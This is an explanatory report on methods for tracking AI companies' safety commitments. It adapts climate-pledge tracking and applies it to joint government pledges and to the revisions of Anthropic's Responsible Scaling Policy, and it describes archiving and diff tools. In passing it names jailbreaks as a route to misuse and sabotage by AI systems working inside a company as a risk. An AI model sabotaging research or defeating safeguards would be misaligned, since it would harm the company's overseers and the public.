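# Methods for tracking whether AI companies keep, revise or quietly drop their safety commitments

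## Climate pledges, AI safety commitments and who checks them

Companies publish promises that can matter a good deal to outsiders. An airline may promise to limit its carbon dioxide emissions by a certain year, and an AI developer may promise to take certain steps before it releases a model that could help someone build a weapon. Here, "commitment" means a company's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, something an outsider could in principle check. The company usually writes the statement, reports on its own progress and can change the text. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have tracked climate commitments for longer than AI safety commitments have existed, so their methods are the obvious starting point for tracking the newer ones.

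Finnair, Finland's national airline, shows why climate pledges can be hard to track. In 2017 it announced that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from the 2013 level. In 2020, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, the airline left that target out of its financial statements. It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

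A reader who saw only Finnair's new statements would have found two climate targets, both more ambitious than the old one. To notice that the old target was no longer mentioned, the reader would have needed the 2017 announcement, or a note of it, and a reason to check. It is also unclear whether Finnair met the 17% target. A study of 1,041 firms found that 320 of them had 2020 targets that disappeared in much the same way.

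### What a climate target contains

A complete emissions target has four parts: a baseline (the year the company measures from), a scope (which emissions count), a size (how large the cut will be) and an end year. With all four, anyone who has the company's emissions report can check its progress. For example, a manufacturer that emitted 200,000 tonnes in 2019 and promised to halve that by 2030 should, on a straight path, be down to about 145,000 tonnes in 2025. Without the baseline or the end year, nobody could calculate that figure.

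A pledged cut can refer to total emissions or to intensity, meaning emissions per unit of business. Finnair's 2017 pledge covered intensity. An airline that promises to cut its intensity by 17%, and does so while carrying 30% more traffic, has kept its promise even though its total emissions have risen by about 8%.

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes:

- **Scope 1** covers direct emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as its vehicles and factories.
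- **Scope 2** covers the emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys.
- **Scope 3** covers everything else along the value chain, from suppliers to the use and disposal of the product. For many firms it is the largest share, and it is the hardest to measure because the data belong to other people.

Scope 2 emissions have a location-based figure, which reflects the average emissions of the local power grid, and a market-based figure, which reflects the company's own electricity contracts and certificates. Nvidia and T-Mobile both reported zero market-based Scope 2 emissions in 2025 despite substantial location-based ones. If a target doesn't specify which figure it uses, the company can choose later.

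Net zero is a longer-range promise by a company to cut its emissions and remove from the atmosphere as much as it still emits. On its own it is closer to an ambition than a target, and companies often attach nearer-term targets to it.

*Emission Impossible*, a report by Jones for The Conference Board, a business research organisation, tracks companies' climate disclosures. In 2025, 84% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a climate target, against 34% of the much broader Russell 3000. The 84% somewhat overstates companies' commitment, because it includes broad aspirations as well as full targets. While 82% of S&P 500 companies disclose Scope 3 emissions, only 33% have an explicit target to reduce them. Of the S&P 500 companies with a Scope 1 target, 58% reported flat or rising Scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. They may still meet their targets, but outsiders can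 see early that they might not.

They can see it partly because other organisations collect and check what companies report. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a nonprofit that collects companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire about their emissions and targets. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) validates the targets companies submit by judging whether they are consistent with climate science. Many companies also pay an independent firm for assurance, a review of their emissions data and calculations. About seven in ten S&P 500 companies had assurance over their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2024.

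The record is still not fully open. CDP told Columbia News Service that it had removed its limited public search function, though it still licenses data to academics at a discount. The researchers who counted the 320 firms could not name them because their data agreement with CDP forbade it.

### Joint promises to governments

AI companies' safety commitments come in two families, and the first consists of pledges that several companies make together, usually at a government's invitation.

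| Date | Pledge | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit | 16 at first, later 20 |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
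| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others |

EPIC, a US privacy group, summarises the 2023 commitments in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The list opens with security testing before release, sharing of information about risk management, and investment in cybersecurity. The summary gives no amount for these activities, so a company that does some testing has arguably complied.

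The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit went further. Signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which outsiders can check for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which shows that twelve of the twenty signatories have published one. Six have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

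The accord of 29 September 2026 takes its name from the Trump administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The White House also calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their most advanced models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it.

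The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the White House task force on AI and the companies added some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December will have met the hiring deadline, whatever the auditor later finds or fails to examine. The consequences of missing a deadline are unknown, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

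Two details of the accord complicate record-keeping. Its primary documents are social media posts, since Trump published the text on Truth Social and the White House published the December dates through an account on X. Also, the September reports list xAI among the signatories, while the December reports list SpaceX. Elon Musk runs both companies, but a database that files promises by company name would show one signatory leaving and another joining.

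The two most recent pledges are looser. The Next Web reported in November that signatories of the Paris Call had promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. One of the ten principles is a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is hard to think of an observation that would show a company had broken this promise, so it barely counts as a commitment by the definition above. LaCasse finds it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

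Some arrangements are never made public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to release its framework for vetting advanced models before launch. Only a select group of companies would know the details, so outsiders would have no text to track.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

The second family, safety frameworks, is more detailed and matters more for tracking. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025)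 lists twelve such policies and compares their texts as of December 2025. METR is not a wholly detached observer, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, though it states that listing a policy is not an endorsement. Laws in California and the EU have since made parts of the practice mandatory for some developers.

Most frameworks work by conditional rules: if a model can do X, the company will do Y. The X is a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a safeguard becomes due. OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical weapons, in the version METR quotes, runs roughly like this:

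1. OpenAI works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, here by helping someone make a weapon.
2. It defines levels. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
3. It tests its models, trying to draw out their full abilities, and judges whether any has reached a level.
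4. If a model is at High, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, safeguards are due during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

Such policies contain two main kinds of safeguards: those that protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft, and those that limit what users can get the model to do. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine also contain conditions for stopping deployment, and eight contain conditions for stopping development.

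Each step in the chain has a weakness. OpenAI decides what counts as "meaningful" help, runs the tests, and judges when a risk is sufficiently small. Amazon's rule takes effect when "evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so if an evaluation misses the capability, the safeguard isn't required. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is young. That is a fair point about the science, but qualitative thresholds also make a breach harder to prove. xAI's document describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI keeps its commitment whether or not it uses them.

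The frameworks also differ more than their shared label suggests. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. It describes Cohere's and Nvidia's documents as centred more on risks in particular domains of use than on catastrophe. All twelve include some provision for updating the policy, so a change to the text is not in itself a broken promise.

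### Where the two kinds of promise differ

Setting an emissions target beside a conditional AI rule shows which climate methods will carry over easily and which will not.

| | Emissions target | Conditional AI safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Falls due | In the end year | When a model reaches a threshold, if one ever does |
| Measure | Tonnes, in total or per unit of business | Test results and the company's reading of them |
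| Coverage | Scopes 1, 2 or 3 | The dangers and models that the framework names |
| Who measures | The company, often with outside assurance | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators |

The most awkward difference is the due date. Trackers know when to check an emissions target with an end year, and if the company has nothing to report that year, the absence is itself a finding. A conditional AI safety rule has no such date. If an AI company never announces that a model has reached a threshold, the model may be harmless, the tests may have been too weak, or the company may have since raised the threshold, and outsiders can't tell which. Removing the rule would not leave a gap in an annual report either, so trackers have to monitor the wording itself.

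A shared unit of measurement matters nearly as much. Two climate analysts who disagree about Nvidia's Scope 2 emissions can at least say which of two published figures each is using. There is no agreed unit for how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, and each company sets its own risk levels, so a rating below "High" at one company can't be assumed to hold at another.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Many climate goals lack a baseline or leave out Scope 3. Nine of the AI frameworks specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models, for instance before each release, and outsiders can partly check this against release dates. The December deadlines under the White House accord are firmer still, and are the closest AI companies have jointly come to setting an end year, but they apply to hiring auditors and setting standards. Jones points out that a company can have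 its climate data reviewed by an independent firm and still be off course for its target, a point that also applies to AI commitments.

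## What counts as keeping, revising or dropping a commitment

Tracking a commitment means checking both whether the company did what it promised and whether the promise has changed. The two are easy to confuse because companies sometimes change a promise soon after failing to keep it. In October 2024, a year after publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported several shortfalls in its own compliance, including a round of model evaluations finished three days after the policy's three-month deadline. At the same time, it issued version 2.0 of the policy, which extended the interval to six months, and said this would prevent rushed work. Someone who read only version 2.0 would not see that Anthropic had missed a deadline.

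A tracker needs one label for the company's conduct and another for the text of the commitment. In this case, Anthropic missed its deadline and then openly revised it, and the tracker should record both.

### Seven outcomes

| Label | Applies to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Conduct | The commitment came due, and public evidence shows that the company did what the wording required |
| Missed | Conduct | The commitment came due, and public evidence, such as the company's own admission, shows that it did not |
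| Impossible to verify | Conduct | The evidence that would settle the matter is not public |
| Openly revised | Text | The company still promises the same action on different terms, and it announced or listed the change |
| Silently revised | Text | The company still promises the same action on different terms, and it neither announced nor listed the change |
| Replaced | Text | The company withdrew the promised action and now promises a different one for the same purpose |
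| Dropped | Text | The company no longer promises that action, or any other for the same purpose |

Trackers should judge conduct by the wording in force on the day the commitment came due, so that a company can't revise a commitment later to hide that it missed it. A commitment that isn't due yet gets no conduct label. A company can replace or drop a commitment silently, so the "replaced" and "dropped" labels need a note on how openly the company did it.

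People often disagree about whether a change is material, meaning that it alters what the company must do, when, or for which models. One way to decide is to look for a concrete situation in which one version of the text requires something and the other doesn't. For example, when a model had been fine-tuned for four more months since its last full evaluation, version 1.0 required another evaluation and version 2.0 doesn't, so the change was material.

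Ambiguous wording needs its own rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decides what an unintentionally ambiguous passage means. A tracker can't use that rule, because the company would then be deciding what it had promised. It is safer to record both readings and label the commitment "kept" only if the company's conduct satisfies both. In an example from the 2024 review, Anthropic had replaced some of its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy. The policy required an update on one reading but not on the other. Anthropic itself reported this as a shortfall.

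The label "impossible to verify" also needs a test, or trackers will apply it to too many commitments. Before using it, a tracker should name the evidence that would settle the question and check that the company hasn't published it.

### Four questions about silence

Critics often accuse companies of changing a policy "quietly", which can mean several things. Four separate questions make the accusation checkable:

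1. Did the company announce the change? An announcement is a post, press statement or similar message, published by the day the change took effect, that would reach people who weren't looking for it.
2. Did the company list the change? The change log in the document, or the company's page of past versions, has to name the particular change. "Minor updates" is not enough.
3. Can a reader still get the old text from the company? Copies that other people saved are useful evidence, but the company deserves no credit for them.
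4. Did the company give a reason for this change? If it did so only after outsiders complained, the tracker should record the date.

A change is silent if the company neither announced nor listed it. The answers to the other two questions show how hard it would be for an outsider to find and assess the change. For instance, Anthropic keeps all the main versions of its policy online, but that helps only readers who already suspect a change and are willing to compare long documents.

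The questions apply to each change rather than to each new version, because a company can publicise a rewrite without mentioning a clause it removed. Even a detailed change list can omit changes, as OpenAI's has.

Four changes by Anthropic give quite different answers:

| Change | Announced | Listed | Old text available | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the 2023 White House commitments from a web page, early 2025 | No | No | Uncertain | Only after outsiders noticed |
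| End of the promise to define ASL-4 in advance, March 2025 | No | In the policy's change log, but not in the note on the version page | Yes | Yes, briefly |
| Narrower security requirement, May 2025 | No | Yes, in both places | Yes | Yes |
| End of the pledge to pause, February 2026 | Yes | Only by a link to the announcement | Yes | Yes, at length |

Anthropic appears in all four partly because it keeps better records than most companies. A company that published no change log or old versions would leave far less to examine.

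### The White House commitments

In early 2025 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its Transparency Hub. This web page, earlier called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", was meant to show how the company was meeting its promises. The deleted items included promises to share information about AI risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal was unintentional and "isn't a change in substance". He said the company was working on a fix and still followed the commitments.

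Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July 2026. It tags each topic with related pledges, including the AI Seoul Summit commitments, a G7 code of conduct and a White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse. The 2023 White House commitments are not among the tags, so if Anthropic made the fix that Clark mentioned, it didn't extend to them. The page also links to half-yearly archives of its old content, starting with January to June 2025. A single file for six months may not show what the page contained in a given week.

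Anthropic did acknowledge the commitments elsewhere. Two months after Clark's reply, it wrote in version 2.2 of its safety policy that the policy helped satisfy "our Voluntary White House Commitments (2023)". Version 3.4, from July 2026, has no such statement.

By the tests above, Anthropic did not drop these commitments in 2025, because a co-founder publicly affirmed them. It did remove them without notice from the place where it had displayed them. A tracker should record a commitment and its location separately, so that a redesigned web page doesn't count as a broken promise. But the public basis for these commitments is now rather thin, since it consists of a reply on social media and a sentence in a superseded document. The sensible next step is to ask the company again and record the answer.

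### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with higher numbers for stricter protection. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include the capability thresholds and the tests that would warn when one was near. Presumably this was meant to ensure that the company never reached one level without knowing the requirements of the next.

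On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The policy then in force did not describe the ASL-4 safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that it planned to add a description later. Under the policy's 2023 wording, Anthropic would have at least partly missed its commitment, but it had changed that wording seven weeks earlier, in version 2.1.

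On its version page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" that clarified thresholds, and did not mention the promise. The change was visible in a redline (a copy with the alterations marked), which the page linked to in May 2025, and in the change log at the back of the policy, where Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. Under the same heading, "Iterative Commitment", the company introduced a substitute commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. It said that thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so the old rule would add needless complexity.

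In May 2025, an Anthropic spokesperson responded to criticism by calling the 2023 text outdated and pointing to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined the levels. The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time. Any change needs a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and approval from the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect directors. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but that policy did not contain the warning tests.

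The right label is "replaced", and the replacement wasn't silent, since Anthropic listed the March 2025 change in one of the two places a reader would check. But "minor updates" was a poor description, because a company that trains an ASL-3 model without having designed its ASL-4 warning tests breaks the 2023 promise and complies with the 2025 one. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to log every future change both on the version page and in the policy's change log.

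### The narrower security requirement

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote on which potential thieves of model weights its ASL-3 security standard must protect against. The standard previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

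The company listed the change as a "minor revision" on its version page and explained it in the policy's change log. The main danger at this level was that large numbers of people would gain access to an unguarded model and use it to help make weapons. This was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway, so employees added little risk. The other danger, sabotage by AI systems doing research inside the company, doesn't generally depend on theft.

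Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had the relevant access. If ordinary research tools counted as systems that process weights, the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. The standard still covered criminal hackers, but they often get in by taking over an employee's account. Some critics also thought that a model able to automate junior researchers' work would be well worth stealing. I find the company's argument stronger for weapons than for automated research, where a rival that stole the model could speed up its own work.

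The timing drew more suspicion than the content. If Anthropic concluded before 14 May that the model might need ASL-3 protection, the stricter wording applied then. The company may not have met it, or may have complied through temporary measures, which the policy allowed. Outsiders had neither the date of that conclusion nor the internal security assessment, so the conduct label is "impossible to verify". Defenders answered that a company learns more about a risk as it nears a threshold, so a late change can be honest. That is true, but a change made a week before the commitment applies leaves no time for others to challenge it.

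People called this change quiet, although it passes three of the four questions about silence. Its text label is "openly revised". The change was also material, whatever the company called it, because the standard covered an employee with access to the weights on 13 May but not on 14 May.

### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under that version, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic couldn't put in place at once, the company would use interim measures of equal strength or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any comparable or stronger model until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

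Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general pledge. The main differences were these:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or a pause | No general pledge to pause, but a promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest threshold for automated AI research | A recommendation for the whole industry |
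| Model able to replace a junior AI researcher | The company must show that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| Reporting | Summaries when it deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future plans | Safeguards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals |

A Risk Report is Anthropic's overall assessment of the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and it gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and its public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, but Anthropic says they are not hard commitments.

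The Roadmap is easier to track than the pledge was because its goals have dates. One goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method that would match or beat all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws, at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and preserves the original wording. Anthropic did the comparison itself, so classifying the goal as kept relies on the company's own evidence.

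Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that strict pledges discourage companies from admitting that a model has crossed a threshold.

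Anthropic announced version 3.0 in a post, gave its reasons and kept the old versions online, so it made the change openly. But it listed the change poorly. In the change log, it called the version a "comprehensive rewrite" and linked to the announcement. In the note on the version page, it mentioned two additions, the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. Someone who relied on the log or the note would not learn that Anthropic had removed the pledge.

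Smaller changes also got less attention. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, found that the new policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks or mentioned cyber operations, and did not explain why. Anthropic covers these threats in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025, so a tracker who watched only the RSP would wrongly record them as dropped. Anthropic has also loosened its rule for changing the policy. Version 2.2 required it to publish the new text before any changes took effect, while version 3.4 allows publication on the same day.

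### Whether the pledge had ever been binding

Anthropic's older policy had an escape clause. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 broadened the clause in October 2024. Anthropic could then lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In return, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

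This change has had less attention than the four cases, and it looks more like a silent revision than any of them. In its change log for version 2.0, Anthropic describes eleven changes but omits this one, and assures readers that it is maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The note on the version page also omits it. Unless the company announced the change elsewhere, it meets the test for a silent revision.

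Because of the clause, Williams and Freund regard all the old commitments as conditional in principle. They add that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected evidence of how strong that impression was. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear, and quoted the 2023 sentence that committed the company to pausing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

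After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the company was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments". Critics object to "implied" because the 2023 text used the word "commit".

To apply the situation test, suppose Anthropic builds a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, and no competitor is close. The old escape clause wouldn't apply, because it depended on a competitor's behaviour. Version 2.2 barred Anthropic from training or deploying such a model without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic expected to be ASL-4. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider set of uses. It doesn't promise to delay, because its two promises to delay cover only models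 that cross the threshold for automated AI research. So even with the escape clause taken at face value, the old text required Anthropic to hold back in at least one situation where the new text doesn't.

That makes the pledge a commitment, and the right label for it is "dropped". Risk Reports don't replace it, because Anthropic could publish a frank report that the risk was unacceptably high and deploy the model anyway. "Missed" would be wrong because nobody has shown that Anthropic reached the conditions for a pause before February 2026 and carried on regardless. Critics who say the company broke its promise mostly mean that people relied on the pledge, some of them when deciding whether to support or work for Anthropic. That complaint holds even if the company never missed the commitment.

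Opinions about the decision itself are less divided than one might expect from the argument over promises. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but that it should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a silent one, but thought it would still make future trust and coordination harder. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and argued that the new commitments still had some weight because outsiders could verify more of them.

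Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they had never thought the company was likely to pause. It could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and invoked the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last of these. Their judgement depends heavily on that prediction, and someone who thought a pause was a real possibility would reasonably see the loss as much larger.

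### Changes after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer definition of the threshold for automated AI research; statement that the company may pause in cases the policy doesn't list |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
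| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; revised rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Further change to the research threshold; fewer employees entitled to unredacted Risk Reports; duty to disclose that redactions exist |

All of these count as open revisions, but they changed the policy in different directions. Version 3.2 gave an outside body more power. Version 3.4 cut the guaranteed readership of unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic justified the cut by citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Version 3.1's sentence about pausing is barely a commitment, since a company is always free to pause.

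The research threshold deserves the closest attention because other promises depend on it. Anthropic treats it as crossed if, among other conditions, AI progress runs at double its earlier rate. Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it, leaving the overall rate constant. Compulsory outside review and both promises to delay apply only to models above this threshold, so changing its definition also changed when those three commitments take effect. A tracker that compared only the wording of those commitments would have missed the change.

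Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which gives readers another place to look.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier the company had dropped its general pledge to pause, so a tracker should record this pause as conduct without a commitment behind it. The pause covers releases, not development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In April thezvi had promised to admit error in public if Anthropic ever paused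 for an extended period at a real cost to itself. The pause is less than a week old, so it is too early to tell whether it will meet that condition.

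## Saving copies of company pages and comparing versions

Trackers need the old wording of a commitment to tell whether a company revised it openly or silently. Anthropic keeps its past versions online, but other companies may not, so trackers save their own dated copies of company pages, called snapshots, and compare each one with the last. Archivists, consumer groups and environmental researchers have done this for years with terms of service and government websites. The same tools work on AI safety policies, but they are much less useful when a company rewrites a whole document.

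### The method step by step

1. Choose the addresses. For an AI company, these are the safety framework, the web page that links to it, any page of past versions, and the news page, where a replacement would probably first appear.
2. Fetch each address on a schedule. Note the time, the country the request came from, and whether the server returned a page or an error.
3. Strip the layout, so that menus, adverts and links to other stories drop out and only the policy remains.
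4. Store the original file and the stripped text, each with its date and a cryptographic hash.
5. Deposit a copy with an independent archive on the same day.
6. Compare the stripped text with the previous one.
7. Publish the difference, along with both full versions, so that others can check it.

Removing everything around the main text before comparing copies of a page helps avoid false alarms. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) appeared in Fortune in April 2025, but a copy from November 2026 also contains that month's oil price and a headline about Airbnb's chief executive. A program that compared the raw pages would report a change almost every day, and people would soon stop reading the reports.

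A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and even a tiny edit changes the result completely. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so if a tracker publishes the hash of its copy on Monday and produces the file in a dispute a year later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. If the stripped text of a page has the same hash as yesterday's, the text hasn't changed and the tracker can skip the comparison.

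But a hash can't show that the file matched the company's page in the first place, because a dishonest tracker could edit the text before hashing it. The fifth step guards against this. If an unconnected archive fetched the same page on the same day and the two texts agree, a forgery would need both organisations to have made the same false change.

A text comparison program finds the longest sequence of lines or words that both versions share in the same order, and reports everything else as removed or added. This works well for small edits. If a company changes "we will test" to "we may test", the program shows one word struck out and another inserted. If the company moves a paragraph, the program shows it as removed from one place and added in another. If the company reorganises the whole document, the program marks so much text as changed that the output is little more useful than the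 two full versions.

### Archives and trackers

The largest archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a US nonprofit that has saved web pages since 1996. Anyone can submit a page for immediate saving, so it is the obvious place to deposit copies. It can show two copies of a page side by side with the changes highlighted, but it doesn't alert anyone when a page changes. It also saves pages at irregular intervals, popular ones often and obscure ones rarely.

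The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, built TOSBack to track changes to websites' policies. In June 2009 it covered 44 policies, highlighted changes with software from the website management system Drupal, and offered a single feed for all of them, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *TOSBack*. Willison liked it but wanted a separate feed for each site. Anyone who tracks AI policies should offer separate feeds too, so that people who follow one company don't have to read through changes at dozens of others.

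Open Terms Archive, which records changes to the terms of online services, is closer to what is needed for tracking AI policies. Its generative AI collection began in September 2023 at a law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, to assess how well AI services complied with draft laws. Volunteers later took it over. A server in London checked 141 sets of terms from 48 services twice a day. The collection is of limited use for tracking safety promises because it covers the terms of AI services, whereas companies publish their safety frameworks separately. It also stopped tracking on 1 December 2025, so it has no record of later changes.

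The project stores its versions with Git, which programmers use to keep a history of their code. Git identifies each saved change by a hash of the content, the date and the identifier of the change before it. If someone altered a version from 2024, its identifier and every later one would change, and anyone with an older copy of the repository could notice.

Open Terms Archive's contributors also write *Memos*, short explanations of particular changes, most with a link to the recorded difference. One covers Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which changed its privacy policy in January 2026 to let outside "collaborators" train AI models on customers' data unless the customer opted out. The same revision removed a statement that Starlink was not knowingly selling user information. The memo's author notes that this leaves open whether Starlink now sells it. Comparing versions can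 show that a company deleted a statement, but not that it has started doing what the statement ruled out. Another memo describes a change to X's rules on automated moderation that the project detected only in the UK version, so a tracker that fetched the page from New York would have missed it.

The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, a network of academics and volunteers formed in late 2016, monitors US government web pages about the environment. Its members use software to find changes and then read the important ones themselves. *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* (2021), by Nost, Gehrke and colleagues, uses this kind of record to estimate that agencies' use of the term "climate change" fell by 38%, and finds that the public lost access to as much as 20% of the Environmental Protection Agency's website. Word counts work on thousands of pages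 at once, but they don't show whether policy changed, because an agency can replace "climate change" with "resilience" and keep the programme, or end the programme without changing the wording.

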